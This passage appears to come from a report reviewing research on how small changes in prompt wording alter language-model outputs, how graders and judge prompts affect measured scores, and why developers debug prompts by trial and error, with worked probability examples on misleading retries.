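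On the other two tests, larger models tended to lose less. Scores on SQuAD, which tests whether models can find answers in Wikipedia passages, fell by an average of 3.4 points with synonyms and 2.7 with rearrangement. On AMEGA, a set of clinical questions with a maximum score of 50 per case, they fell by 1.3 and 0.5. The ranking of the 23 models on MMLU hardly changed, even though their accuracy dropped.

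*Evaluating Prompt Brittleness and Robustness in Large Language Models* (Sanghvi, 2026) also found that brittleness depends on the task. In about 11,800 queries to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, results on sentiment classification were consistent across versions of a prompt, while results on reasoning depended heavily on the prompt's form.

A far larger study used whole instructions instead of test questions. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, took 12,000 instructions for tasks such as coding, maths and creative writing, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write ten new versions of each. With the originals, this made 132,000 prompts. Qwen-plus answered them all, and Grok 4 Fast marked the answers from 1 to 100. For each instruction, the researchers calculated the mean score of the 11 versions and their standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores typically lie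 from the mean. They then fitted this line:

mean score = 93.6 − 1.08 × standard deviation

The line accounts for 70% of the variation in mean scores. The researchers call it a scaling law and take it as evidence that effective prompts also tend to be stable. But part of the relationship is arithmetic. If ten versions of an instruction score 90 and an eleventh scores 30, the eleventh lowers the mean from 90 to 84.5 and raises the standard deviation from 0 to about 17. The mean and standard deviation would therefore tend to move in opposite directions even if nothing about good prompts made them stable.

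The study is also a poor guide to how much harmless rewording matters. Two of the ten new versions added irrelevant background, two made the instruction vaguer, and two added typos and other noise. The judge compared all 11 answers with the original instruction, so an answer that correctly followed a vaguer version could lose marks. The judge's prompt also told it to use the whole scale and to give different scores for even subtle differences, which would exaggerate any variation.

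### The objection that graders create the effect

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers mark answers. A strict grader can reject correct answers, and some templates may lead to more of these rejections than others.

They tested seven models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Ministral-8B, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. For each of six tests, they used 12 templates paraphrased by GPT-4o, with different instructions and answer formats. They compared traditional scoring with an LLM judge, which received the question, the correct answer and the model's full reply. On the multiple-choice tests, traditional scoring meant ranking the possible answers by probability.

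The difference could be enormous. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under traditional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the LLM judge, the standard deviation was half a point. (The study also gives a range of 17 points under the judge, but 12 scores with so small a standard deviation can't differ by more than about 2.5 points.)

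Model rankings also became more consistent. The table shows the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, for the same models in both columns.

| Test | Traditional scoring | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (science) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 0.96 | 0.96 |

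Results on MATH hardly changed because its traditional grader already used software that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions, so it can accept a correct answer in another form. A program that suits the task can therefore do as well as an LLM judge.

The case is weaker for GPQA, where the correlation for the four open-weight models was only 0.50 even with the judge. Including the three proprietary models raises it to 0.90, but that may be because large differences in ability are easier to rank consistently.

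On the multiple-choice tests, traditional scoring uses the probabilities of the possible answers, while the judge marks a reply the model wrote. Some of the improvement may therefore come from letting the model write a reply rather than from the judge's tolerance for different phrasing.

Hua and colleagues also had people mark 600 answers per test, from one model answering 50 questions with all 12 templates. Human markers and the LLM judge mostly agreed. But all 12 templates led to the same verdict on only 73% of the questions, and on GPQA the figure was 52%. The researchers present this as strong consistency, but for someone who maintains a prompt, it means that at least one template changed the result on about a quarter of the questions, even with human marking. A typical edit would change far fewer answers, because a question counts here even if only one template gave a different result.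 Overall accuracy can hide such changes, as it did in Kutakh's maths test.

### Which failures remain with a better grader

The two sides mostly agree about ordinary paraphrases. Hua and colleagues found little effect on accuracy once they used a judge, and Romanou and colleagues found losses of about one point or less for every model except GPT-5. Their disagreement is about formatting and noise.

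A strict text match can't explain all of the losses from noise. In the multiple-choice tests of Romanou and colleagues, the model could reason freely but had to put a letter in an answer tag, and the grader looked only at that letter. A model therefore couldn't lose marks for phrasing the right answer differently, though it could for leaving out the tag. In a further test with Claude Opus 4.5, the researchers ruled out missing tags as a cause by excluding questions where they could not extract an answer. Typos, deleted words and extra spaces still lowered the model's accuracy slightly, from 92.0% to 89.2%.

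Missing tags probably do explain some of the largest changes. When the prompts included few-shot examples, quotation marks lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average from 33.1% to 10.7%. Random guessing would score roughly 20% to 25% on these tests, so the model was probably failing to give a usable letter in many of its replies, as Hua and colleagues would predict.

Code seems to offer a cleaner test, because the grader runs the program and the model's phrasing doesn't affect the score. Word-level changes cut scores almost to zero on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks. Qwen3-32B fell from 37.2% to 0.9%, and Llama-3.3-70B from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models had copied the damage into their programs, for example by writing "numbe r" for "number". These failures are real, since the programs don't run, but a change that puts a space inside a variable name is hard to call harmless.

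The maths results are less convincing. On GSM8K, padding lowered Qwen3-32B from 65.1% to 20.5%, while augmentation raised Llama-3.3-70B from 53.8% to 65.6%. Romanou and colleagues attribute Qwen's drop to unstable reasoning. But both models' starting scores were surprisingly low for school maths. The much smaller phi-2 got 60% on a sample of the same problems in the rerun by Długosz and colleagues. A grader that marked many correct answers wrong would explain the low starting scores, and perhaps why adding a persona or an emotional phrase seemed to improve arithmetic.

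The earlier studies are open to the same objection. Sclar and colleagues scored answers by probability or by the first words of the reply. Su and colleagues scored the open-weight models by probability and GPT-4o with a text pattern, which they had to rewrite after the original failed to parse its replies properly. Some of GPT-4o's 45.6-point spread may therefore come from answers that the new pattern also missed. Someone would have to read the replies to find out.

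The results from Kostić and colleagues on SQuAD suggest that both sides are partly right. Averaged over the 23 models, synonyms lowered scores by 4.2 points when the answer had to match exactly, and by 1.8 points on a measure that gives credit for similar meaning. The second measure still showed a loss, but its partial credit makes all differences look smaller, so the two numbers are not fully comparable.

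The objection is strongest against claims about what models know or can do. It matters less to a developer whose software depends on a fixed format. In the invented refund example, an LLM judge would accept the right amount inside a sentence, but the payment program would not. The strict grader is the right one here because the developer needs to know that a change of wording can break the format.

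### Safety scores from a single prompt

Researchers also use prompts to test whether a model behaves safely. The score can be affected by both the prompt given to the model and the prompt given to the LLM judge that grades its replies.

*Safety-Flag* (2026) tests how well models decide whether to flag text as content moderators. It rewords the policy in the prompt and, separately, swaps the letters that stand for "flag" and "do not flag". On an ethics test, Gemma-2-9B originally flagged 26% of the acceptable cases and missed 6% of the unacceptable ones. After the swap, it flagged 4% of the acceptable cases and missed 46% of the unacceptable ones. The same model would look overcautious with the original letters and lax with the swapped ones. Rewording the policy had little effect, with 30% of the acceptable cases flagged and 6% of the unacceptable ones missed.

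Llama-3.1-8B was sensitive to both changes. On XSTest, which mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, it wrongly flagged 97% of the harmless requests with the original prompt, 49% with the reworded policy and 33% with the letters swapped. These are small, older models, so the figures don't apply to current ones. But grading can't explain the differences, because each answer was a single choice between two options.

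The judge's prompt can matter just as much. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compares 12 wordings of the judge's instructions, using Anthropic's Sonnet to judge responses from six models. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses labeled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a difference of 24.2 percentage points. Four of the six models had differences of more than 13 points.

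Most of this variation came from superficial wording. The average difference was 13.4 points across all 12 prompts and 10.8 among those with the same structure and framing. So replacing a strict text match with an LLM judge, as Hua and colleagues recommend, removes one source of brittleness but adds a judge prompt that can also be brittle. The risk is probably greater for safety tests than for factual ones, because safety tests often have no agreed answer for the judge to compare with the reply.

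Tests of a model's opinions or values also need separate checks. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) compared three sets of factual questions with three sets about political views and values, using four families of models. They changed the wording, framing and format, and recorded whether the model gave the same answer. The effect of each kind of change depended significantly on whether the questions were factual. A format that gives stable answers on MMLU may therefore give unstable ones in a survey of political attitudes.

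A safety score from one prompt is best read as one value from a range of unknown width. If a report gives a harmful-response rate of 13%, another reasonable wording might have given 20% or 35%, and readers can't tell from the single figure. Comparing two models on the same prompt helps only if its wording affects both in the same way, and the moderation results suggest that it often won't. A 5-point difference between two models should hold across several wordings of both prompts and be larger than the difference between repeated runs of the same wording.

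## Why small changes alter the answer

Some failures come from a gap in the prompt, and others from the way a model processes text. Most evidence about this processing comes from small open-weight models, because researchers need to read a model's internal numbers and outsiders can't do that with commercial models such as Claude or GPT.

### Choices that the prompt leaves open

An underspecified prompt allows several valid replies. In the invented refund example, the template has no rule for an email about two orders, so a reply with a total and a reply with a question are both defensible. Which one the model produces may depend on its tendencies and on small details of the email.

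Yang and colleagues measured how well models fill such gaps. They drew up 20 requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. Each prompt stated 10 of the requirements, and the researchers checked the replies against all 20. In 41.1% of cases, GPT-4o, o3-mini or Llama-3.3-70B met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for formatting requirements, such as opening with a summary, but 22.9% for requirements that apply only under certain conditions, such as giving a weather warning. A developer who tries a few typical inputs can easily overlook a missing conditional requirement.

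The models' guesses about unstated requirements were also unstable. When the rest of the prompt changed, success on these requirements varied more than twice as much as on stated ones. With new model versions, success fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly double the share for stated ones.

Models follow each requirement less reliably when a prompt contains many, so stating every requirement doesn't solve the problem. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements in one prompt, the average was 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama-3.3-70B. Some of the requirements conflicted, but models also neglected others that had no obvious conflict.

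Underspecification may also explain part of the sensitivity to wording that earlier studies measured, because many of them used prompts with no instructions. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, compared ten such minimal prompts with ten that stated the task and the allowed answers. On MMLU, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B averaged 43.6% with the minimal prompts (standard deviation 14.4 points) and 57.0% with the fuller ones (standard deviation 0.6 points). But all three base models did worse with the fuller prompts when sorting news stories by topic.

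The minimal prompts gave the answer words very low probabilities. For the news stories, Llama-3.1-8B gave "sports" an average probability of 0.025%, versus 7.7% with the fuller prompts. Pecher and colleagues scored the model by comparing the answer words only with each other. By that measure, the model still sorted roughly 66% to 75% of the stories correctly with minimal prompts, while guessing among four topics would get 25%. Their argument that comparing such low probabilities is close to random is therefore too strong.

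The researchers also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the numbers inside each layer of the model. The probes did well on the middle layers with both kinds of prompt, but their accuracy dropped towards chance in the last layers. This suggests that the model has the information it needs but has trouble turning it into a reply. However, a probe can only show that the information is present, so the model may not be using it.

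Underspecification can't be the whole explanation. The WhatCounts questions leave almost nothing open, and accuracy still depended on what the models were counting.

### How a rewording moves the model's internal state

A model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, which it revises layer by layer. The vector at the last position, called the hidden state, determines the probabilities for the next token. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, ask how much those probabilities change when a rewording moves the hidden state. For a small move, a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats a curve as a straight line near one point, gives

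log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

Here h₀ is the hidden state for the original prompt and h₁ is the one for the reworded prompt. The token y is usually the correct answer, and π(y | h) is the probability that the model gives it. Each number in the gradient g is the rate at which the log probability of y changes as the corresponding number in h₀ changes. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results.

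The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then puts a ceiling on the effect:

|log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. If a rewording barely moves the hidden state, or if the output barely changes when the hidden state moves, the effect must be small. A large upper bound allows a large effect but doesn't guarantee one, because moving the hidden state at right angles to g doesn't change the output.

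Liu and Chu tested 11 models, none larger than 4 billion parameters, with 12 templates for the same questions. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between the hidden states for different templates of the same question grew from nearly 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not enough to stop the upper bound on the difference in outputs from rising. In an image classifier, by contrast, pictures of the same class moved closer together through most of the network. Liu and Chu conclude that language models disperse prompts with the same meaning rather than cluster them.

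This comparison is weak. The image classifier's vectors were first scaled to length 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. The language models' vectors can't have been scaled this way, because a distance of 70 would then be impossible. Hidden states often get longer from layer to layer, so the distance between two prompts' hidden states can grow even while their directions become more alike. A test of clustering would also have to include prompts with different meanings.

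*Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026), by contrast, found that in most layers, a prompt changed a model's hidden states in largely the same way across rewordings. The researchers fitted a transformation that turns the hidden states under one prompt into those under another, such as a reworded version of "What emotion does this text express?" They then compared the transformation's output with the hidden states for the original wording, on texts they had not used for fitting.

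Liu and Chu also replaced one prompt's hidden state partway through the model with that of a reworded prompt, then let the computation continue. For Qwen1.5-4B on science questions, doing this three-quarters of the way through cut the average difference in log probability from 2.49 to 0.73, or from about a twelvefold difference in probability to about twofold. Liu and Chu take this as proof that distance causes sensitivity. But copying part of one computation into another tends to make the results more alike in any model, even one that doesn't disperse prompts.

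Underspecification in their templates may also account for some of the original difference. Some templates ask for a letter or end with "Answer:", while others just list the options. A model can give the letter B a much lower probability because it is about to write a sentence, even if that sentence would name option B.

Typos moved the hidden state furthest in most of the models, followed by errors in spacing and punctuation, and then paraphrases. This fits Brittlebench's finding that word-level noise did more damage than rewording.

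### When the signal for the task is too weak

In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that represent the task itself. They compared instructions, such as "The capital city of Japan is", with lists of examples, such as "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". When the task was to give a word's opposite, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy could differ fourfold between prompts.

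Attention heads are components that carry information between positions in the text. The researchers translated each head's output into the words it favoured most. Some heads, which the researchers call lexical task heads, favoured words that describe the task, such as "cities" for the capital-city prompts and "opposite" for the antonym prompts. Others, called retrieval heads, favoured the answer, such as "Tokyo". Across 17 simple tasks, instructions and examples shared an average of 73% of their lexical task heads.

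Yang, Li and colleagues found that successful prompts activated more of the heads that different prompts share, and activated them more strongly. For failed prompts, they then replaced the output of these heads with a scaled-up average of their output on successful prompts. This repaired some of the failures, and more of the retrieval heads favoured the right answer. In a coding test, a moderate boost to the heads for Python made the model switch from JavaScript to Python 90% of the time, but a stronger boost made it repeat the word "Python".

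A prompt can also activate the wrong task. One prompt asked for each product's maker by listing examples: "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:". The correct answer was Dodge, but the model answered "America". Hwasong-6 is a missile, and North Korea is both its maker and its country. Ambiguous examples like this one weakened the attention heads for the intended task and strengthened those for naming a country.

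The researchers describe this as only a partial mechanism. Activating the heads recovered as little as 10% of performance on some tasks and as much as 90% on others. Their method also needs tasks that a few words can describe, and it is unclear what the equivalent would be for a prompt with eight instructions, like the refund template. The definition is also lenient, since a head qualifies if one of its ten highest-ranked words is on a list of words for the task in at least a tenth of the prompts.

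### When a phrasing suits one case and not another

Changing a prompt's template can change how a model reads the question inside it. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model has to choose which of four animals does not lay eggs. The model correctly chose dogs, but it chose a wrong answer when "Answers" in the template was changed to "ANSWERS".

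The researchers hid the words of the question and the options in every possible combination, and calculated how much each group of words contributed to the correct answer's score. The contribution of "lay" and "eggs" together stayed at about 0.6, but that of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06, as if the model had lost the link between the negation and the right animal. In the open-weight models they compared this way, most of the important contributions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. The contributions add up to the model's score by definition, so they describe how the model responds to text with missing words and may not match the steps it actually takes.

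If the effect of a template depends on the question, one phrasing can work for one case and fail for another. Suppose that two phrasings of a prompt give these results on two cases:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrasing A | right | wrong | 50% |
| Phrasing B | wrong | right | 50% |

The spread is zero, so the prompt looks perfectly robust, yet the result of each case depends entirely on the phrasing. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, measures this with

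interaction fraction = 1 − global span / local span

The global span is the best phrasing's accuracy minus the worst phrasing's. The local span is the gap between the best and worst result for each case, averaged over all cases. In the table, the global span is 0 and the local span is 100 points, so the fraction is 1. If phrasing A were right on both cases and phrasing B wrong on both, both spans would be 100 points and the fraction would be 0.

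Across 11 test sets and four models, comparing the best and worst phrasing overall hid an average of 54% of the variation in individual cases. The average was over 70% on WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and 15% on HellaSwag, where a few templates did badly on nearly everything. It was lower for the larger model in each family, at 53% versus 57% for the two Llama models and 41% versus 66% for the two Qwen models.

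Errors scattered at random over the cases could also produce a high fraction, so it doesn't mean that each case has a phrasing that suits it for some discoverable reason. With more than two phrasings, the fraction could even be high if one phrasing were right every time and the rest failed on different cases, although Sadrieh reports that a single template is rarely best or worst throughout. The scores also depend on word overlap with a reference answer. When Sadrieh instead ranked the allowed answers by probability, the gap between the best and worst templates shrank for every model.

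### Conflicting lessons in training

Sadrieh looks for a cause in how models learn. During training, the gradient indicates whether to raise or lower each of the model's parameters. Sadrieh trained models on several phrasings of the same examples and compared the gradients from each phrasing. In Llama-3.2-1B, 57% of the parameters would be raised by one phrasing and lowered by another, and averaging the gradients reduced their size by about a fifth.

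The 57% is well below the rate expected by chance. Each training set had about five phrasings, and if their gradients pointed in random directions, they would conflict on about 94% of the parameters. The gradients mostly agreed, with some interference.

Sadrieh's remedy, Prompt-TIES, discards the smallest 20% of each phrasing's gradient. For each parameter, it finds the direction with the greater total weight and averages only the gradients that point that way. A variant called Prompt-DARE discards 20% at random and scales up the rest. In the two small models, with about 1 billion parameters or fewer, these methods roughly halved the variation between phrasings on cases the model could solve with at least one phrasing. They did little to improve the worst phrasing, and the interaction fraction was 50.5% with Prompt-TIES, only slightly below the 53.5% with ordinary training on mixed phrasings.

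The advantage disappeared in the two models with 8 billion parameters. Sadrieh attributes this to LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small set of added weights, because the updates it produces may be hard to combine one parameter at a time. But only the large models used LoRA, so their size could equally be the reason.

Another experiment in the thesis bears on the idea that dispersal causes brittleness. Sadrieh trained the two small models to give prompts with the same meaning similar hidden states, and to keep those states apart from the states for other prompts. The hidden states changed as intended, but the answers varied as much as before or slightly more. The average score barely changed for one model and fell by 4.4 points for the other. At least in these models, bringing the hidden states together was not enough to make prompts robust.

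### Which failures the causes predict

If the cause is underspecification, prompts should fail in rare cases and after model updates, wherever the prompt has no rule and the model has been guessing well. If the task signal is weak or divided, the model should instead competently do a neighbouring task, such as naming the country rather than the company. On the Taylor account, typos should do more harm than paraphrases. If the effect of a phrasing depends on the case, a new wording will fix some cases and break others while overall accuracy hardly changes, as happened when Kutakh changed the names and numbers in maths problems.

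None of these explanations makes it possible to predict which edit will break a given prompt. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Razavi, Soltangheis et al., 2025) tested several ways of predicting whether a model would answer a question correctly in a given wording, using 11,469 trivia and research questions with nine rewordings each. On the trivia questions, the best method was right 66% of the time, while the models' predictions about their own answers were close to chance. On the harder questions, the best method was right 71% of the time, but the models answered so few correctly that always predicting failure would have been right nearly 90% of the time.

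Similarity in meaning is also a poor predictor of whether two prompts will give the same answer. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, reworded the instructions for LLM judges and found almost no correlation (−0.11) between how similar two wordings were and how consistently the judges marked. All the wordings were very similar, which makes a correlation hard to detect. But the researchers also sorted the differences into six kinds, such as whether the prompt gives the judge a role, and none consistently improved agreement.

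Even examining a model's internal state may not explain why a small change in wording alters its answer. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026), Llama-3.2-3B had to count ten repeated items under five wordings of one instruction. It answered 14 with the original wording, 8 with two others, and 10 with the other two. Just before a late layer that helps produce the answer, the model's internal state corresponded to 10 both for the original wording and for one that gave the right answer. The researchers could not find a single mechanism that distinguished these two wordings, so they reported the measurements for each wording separately.

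## How people debug prompts, and why by trial and error

Most people debug a prompt by changing something, running it again and reading the reply. This is understandable, because even researchers who can inspect a model's internal state can't say which edit will fix a given prompt. But people also skip checks they could run, and they often stop as soon as they see one good reply.

### Novices and a cooking chatbot

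In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023), Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues asked ten people with no expertise in AI to improve a chatbot that talks its user through a recipe. The participants edited the chatbot's instructions and tried them out in conversation. They could also test a changed prompt systematically by rerunning it on earlier conversations, but they hardly used this feature. Typically, a participant noticed a bad reply, added an instruction, saw one good reply and declared success. Few checked whether an old error had returned.

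The researchers attribute this partly to participants' experience of instructing other people and partly to a tendency to overgeneralise. One check is often enough with people, since a trainee cook who explains a step properly after a reminder can presumably do so again. But a language model samples its words anew on every run, so one good reply is much weaker evidence that the next will be good.

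The chatbot ran on GPT-3, which followed instructions far less well than current models, so the study is a poor guide to how often prompts fail today. It also had only ten participants and one task. The later studies don't repeat the experiment, but they find similar habits among people with more experience and better models. In *Botender*, Kuo, Seering and colleagues (2026) summarise research that similarly shows novices tuning a prompt for the one situation they have in mind, with edits that can make the bot worse in situations they had checked earlier or never considered.

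### Experienced developers

Even developers with a lot of practice can be unsure how a model will behave. Liang and colleagues interviewed 20 developers in 2024. The median participant had 8.5 years of programming experience and had written ten prompt programs. Eleven of the 20, including some who had written dozens of prompts, said they were not always confident that they understood how the model would behave, and one called the work "a science of faith".

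The developers also disagreed about few-shot examples. Nine used them to get better results, while three avoided them because they thought the model would imitate the examples too closely. Both groups may have been right about their own tasks and models.

When a prompt failed, six developers resorted to shotgun debugging, the researchers' term for trying random changes until something works. Eight said their changes did not always fix the error. Eight also described prompts that suddenly got worse, often because the developers had added new requirements. One said earlier instructions would then "deactivate". This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that models follow each requirement less reliably as the list gets longer. Another developer's team switched to a slightly different model version, which "broke almost everything", and had to rewrite many of its prompts.

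*Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a second study by some of the same researchers, looked at what developers need to know when they edit a prompt. It reused 16 of the earlier interviews, so those are not independent evidence. The researchers also watched eight students change prompts in their own projects and surveyed 50 developers, including those eight. For each task, the table gives the share who said they did it often or always and the share who said help from a tool would be very or extremely useful.

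| Task | Frequent | Help wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Trying fixes for unwanted behaviour | 81% | 75% |
| Checking behaviour after a change | 69% | 76% |
| Forming hypotheses about the behaviour | 68% | 61% |
| Looking for the cause in the prompt's text | 63% | 68% |
| Understanding the set of test examples | 52% | 79% |
| Looking for the cause by comparing two versions | 49% | 62% |

Trying fixes was the most frequent of the 25 tasks in the survey, but anyone who repairs a prompt has to do this, so it doesn't by itself show that developers work at random. It is more revealing that only about half of the developers often thought about which examples they were testing on, although this was the task where most of them wanted help. The sample was small, and only about 5% of the people invited by email completed the survey, so differences of a few points mean little.

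The eight students did most of their checking by eye. One switched between the old and new outputs in a code editor. Another described the process as "a lot of manual comparison and eyeballing". A third changed models during testing, forgot which one an earlier run had used, and had to look it up in the project's GitHub history. Students whose prompts sorted things into categories could list the wrong answers and look for patterns. Those whose prompts produced open-ended text were less likely to do this and relied more on trial and error.

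### Gut feeling at work

Two studies from 2026 describe similar habits in companies. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who build products on existing models in fields such as health care, law and education. Twelve started with "vibe checks", trying the product informally and judging whether the replies seemed right. Most of them found it hard to explain what they were looking for.

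An informal check can still be careful. One designer of a creative writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for several fictional characters, read the replies aloud, and recorded a score out of ten for each in a large spreadsheet. The scores were subjective, but the designer could compare prompts across several cases and review the results later.

Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, interviewed five industry practitioners and found a split between quick checks and rare formal ones. In one team, three developers met for an hour or two, typed in about 100 queries and settled on the prompt if the results looked good. That is far better than one retry, but unless the team saves the queries and expected answers, it has to improvise a new session after the next edit. Another practitioner said a full human review was possible only about once a month, so most edits in between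 had no proper check.

A third interviewee spent two months only adjusting prompts. Accuracy rose, but "at some point we just had to settle," the interviewee said. Without a fixed set of test cases, a team can't easily tell whether it has reached the limit of the model, reached the limit of the prompt, or just run out of patience.

### Why the habit persists

Running a prompt is the only way to learn how it behaves. A programmer can often read code and work out what it will do with a given input, but nobody can do this reliably with a prompt, because the result depends on a model whose workings the developer can't inspect. A run usually takes seconds, so trying an edit is quicker than reasoning about whether it should work.

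Seeing the model's replies also helps people decide what they want. One developer interviewed by Liang and colleagues estimated that about 80% of the requirements came from observation, so a test written on the first day would have missed most of them.

Proper testing, by contrast, needs examples with known answers, and both labeling the examples and running the tests can be expensive. Parnin, Soares and colleagues interviewed 26 software engineers who were adding AI assistants to products (*Building Your Own Product Copilot*, 2023). One team paid outside workers to label about 10,000 responses because the job was too tedious and slow to do internally. One engineer estimated that each automated test cost one or two cents, which added up over many tests. Another tried to automate the tests and was asked to stop because of the cost, and a third had to suspend testing because it was slowing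 down the live product.

Those prices are from 2023, and the cost of running a model has changed. The human work is harder to avoid, because someone still has to decide what the right answer is, and reasonable people may disagree. One developer who had colleagues label data found that some labels were wrong because the colleagues didn't know enough about the subject.

Part of the problem may be that the software leaves testing to the user. Lee and Kahng built a system that suggests difficult inputs, has the user mark the replies, saves the marked cases and reruns them after every edit. In a study with 16 participants, people who used this system built larger test sets and wrote more detailed instructions than people who used a simpler version. The novices with the cooking chatbot also had a test feature, but they had to decide to use it.

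Many tasks also have no obvious measure of success. A summary, for example, can be accurate and complete but still useless to its reader. Developers told Liang and colleagues that it was hard to "quantify the concept of good", and most of them judged replies by reading them. Those who used an LLM judge instead had to worry about its errors too. One developer said that about a tenth of the failures the judge reported were its own mistakes.

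Even the people in charge of a product can misjudge its replies. One person interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues described test sessions where the model did something only roughly related to the user's request. The engineers watching thought it was a bug, but the user was delighted and thought it was exactly right.

A team may also have reliable test results and not know how to act on them, which Van der Maden and colleagues call the results-actionability gap. A product that searches documents before answering can fail because of the prompt, the search or the model, and a low score doesn't identify which. Changing the prompt is usually the quickest thing to try, whether or not the prompt is at fault. Liang, Yang and colleagues reviewed 72 existing tools and found none that shows which part of an edit caused a change in behaviour, or how representative a set of test examples is.

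Published advice on prompting transfers poorly. Six of the 20 developers in the earlier interviews doubted that guides and expert tips had improved their prompts. One said that some of the best practices from their own company "just straight up didn't work". Such failures would be expected if the effect of a phrasing depends on the model and the case, as it did with the separators that Su and colleagues tested. So a developer who reads a tip still has to run the prompt to see whether it applies.

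### When retrying is enough

Trial and error is a sensible method for a question that someone asks only once. Building a test set would take longer than the task, and the prompt doesn't need to work again.

*MonitrLLM* (2026), a study of how people use language models, found at least one follow-up prompt in 61.5% of conversations. The median number of user messages was two in successful conversations and four in failed ones. This suggests that repeated attempts become a bad sign after a while, though not that retrying causes failure, because people tend to keep going when they haven't yet got what they want. One participant gave up on a long coding session because it had become "too much work to continue troubleshooting".

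Rewording a prompt may keep failing because the model lacks information that no rewording will supply. *Understanding and supporting how developers prompt for LLM-powered code editing in practice* used activity logs from a company's programming software and found that frequent re-prompting was a sign of developers struggling to communicate what they wanted. The researchers sorted the unsatisfactory requests into five kinds of missing detail. After two or three failures, looking for what the prompt leaves out is probably better than rewording it again.

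Van der Maden and colleagues go further, arguing that vibe checks in professional work are a necessary adaptation to unpredictable models and not a failure of method. Their argument is convincing for the start of a project, when nobody yet knows what can go wrong. One participant used informal prompting to work out what to look for, then generated a larger batch of replies with different prompts and settings for users to rate.

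The argument for trial and error is much weaker when someone has to decide whether a prompt is fixed, because a few good replies don't show how often the prompt will work on future inputs.

### How a useless edit appears to work

The invented refund prompt shows how easily a retry can mislead. Suppose the model gives the correct reply, 65, in six of 20 runs of the original template on the email about the $40 kettle and the $25 lamp. Twenty runs give only a rough estimate, but for simplicity this example treats the chance of success as exactly 30%.

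The employee who has to fix the prompt hasn't done those 20 runs and has seen only one failure. They put the words "one refund amount" in capitals and try the email again. Even if the edit has no effect, the retry has a 30% chance of producing 65, which would make the edit look like a fix.

If the retry fails, the employee will probably try something else, such as adding "please" or moving the last instruction to the top. Suppose that these edits are useless too. If the employee tries five useless edits once each, the chance that at least one appears to work is

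1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

or about 83%. Someone who keeps editing until 65 appears will need 1/0.3, or about 3.3 attempts on average. The last edit before the success gets the credit, although the template is no better than before.

Such false lessons can spread to other prompts, and may be one reason why experienced developers hold contradictory beliefs about what works. One participant in the interviews by Liang and colleagues wanted shorter explanations of code for a reader at sixth-grade level, and got them after telling the model that "sixth graders don't really like reading". The sentence may well have helped, but a developer who had seen only one shorter reply couldn't have told a real effect from luck.

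Someone who needs the amount only once, and can recognise the right answer, has the same 83% chance of getting it within five attempts. The shop also needs the template to work the next time, and the chance of that is still 30%.

Repeating the test helps a lot. A useless edit passes three runs in a row with probability 0.3³, or 2.7%. If the employee tries five useless edits and runs each three times, the chance that at least one passes all three runs is about 13%, which is not negligible but is much lower than the 83% for single runs. One engineer interviewed by Parnin and colleagues ran each test ten times and required at least seven successes. A useless edit to the refund prompt would pass that test about 1% of the time.

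A pass is also weaker evidence of a fix when few edits work. Suppose one edit in five fixes the prompt completely and the other four do nothing. Out of 100 edits, all 20 real fixes pass a single retry, but so do about 24 of the 80 useless ones. An edit that passes is therefore more likely to be useless than to be a real fix. If the employee requires three passes in a row, only about two useless edits pass, and roughly 90% of the edits that pass are real fixes.

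A single retry can also make someone throw away a good edit. An edit that raises the chance of success from 30% to 80% will still fail one retry in five. The rule of three passes in a row would reject this edit almost half the time, while the engineer's rule of seven out of ten would accept it about 88% of the time. However, a prompt that works 80% of the time is still far too unreliable to send out payments, so passing such a test shows that the prompt has improved, not that it is reliable.

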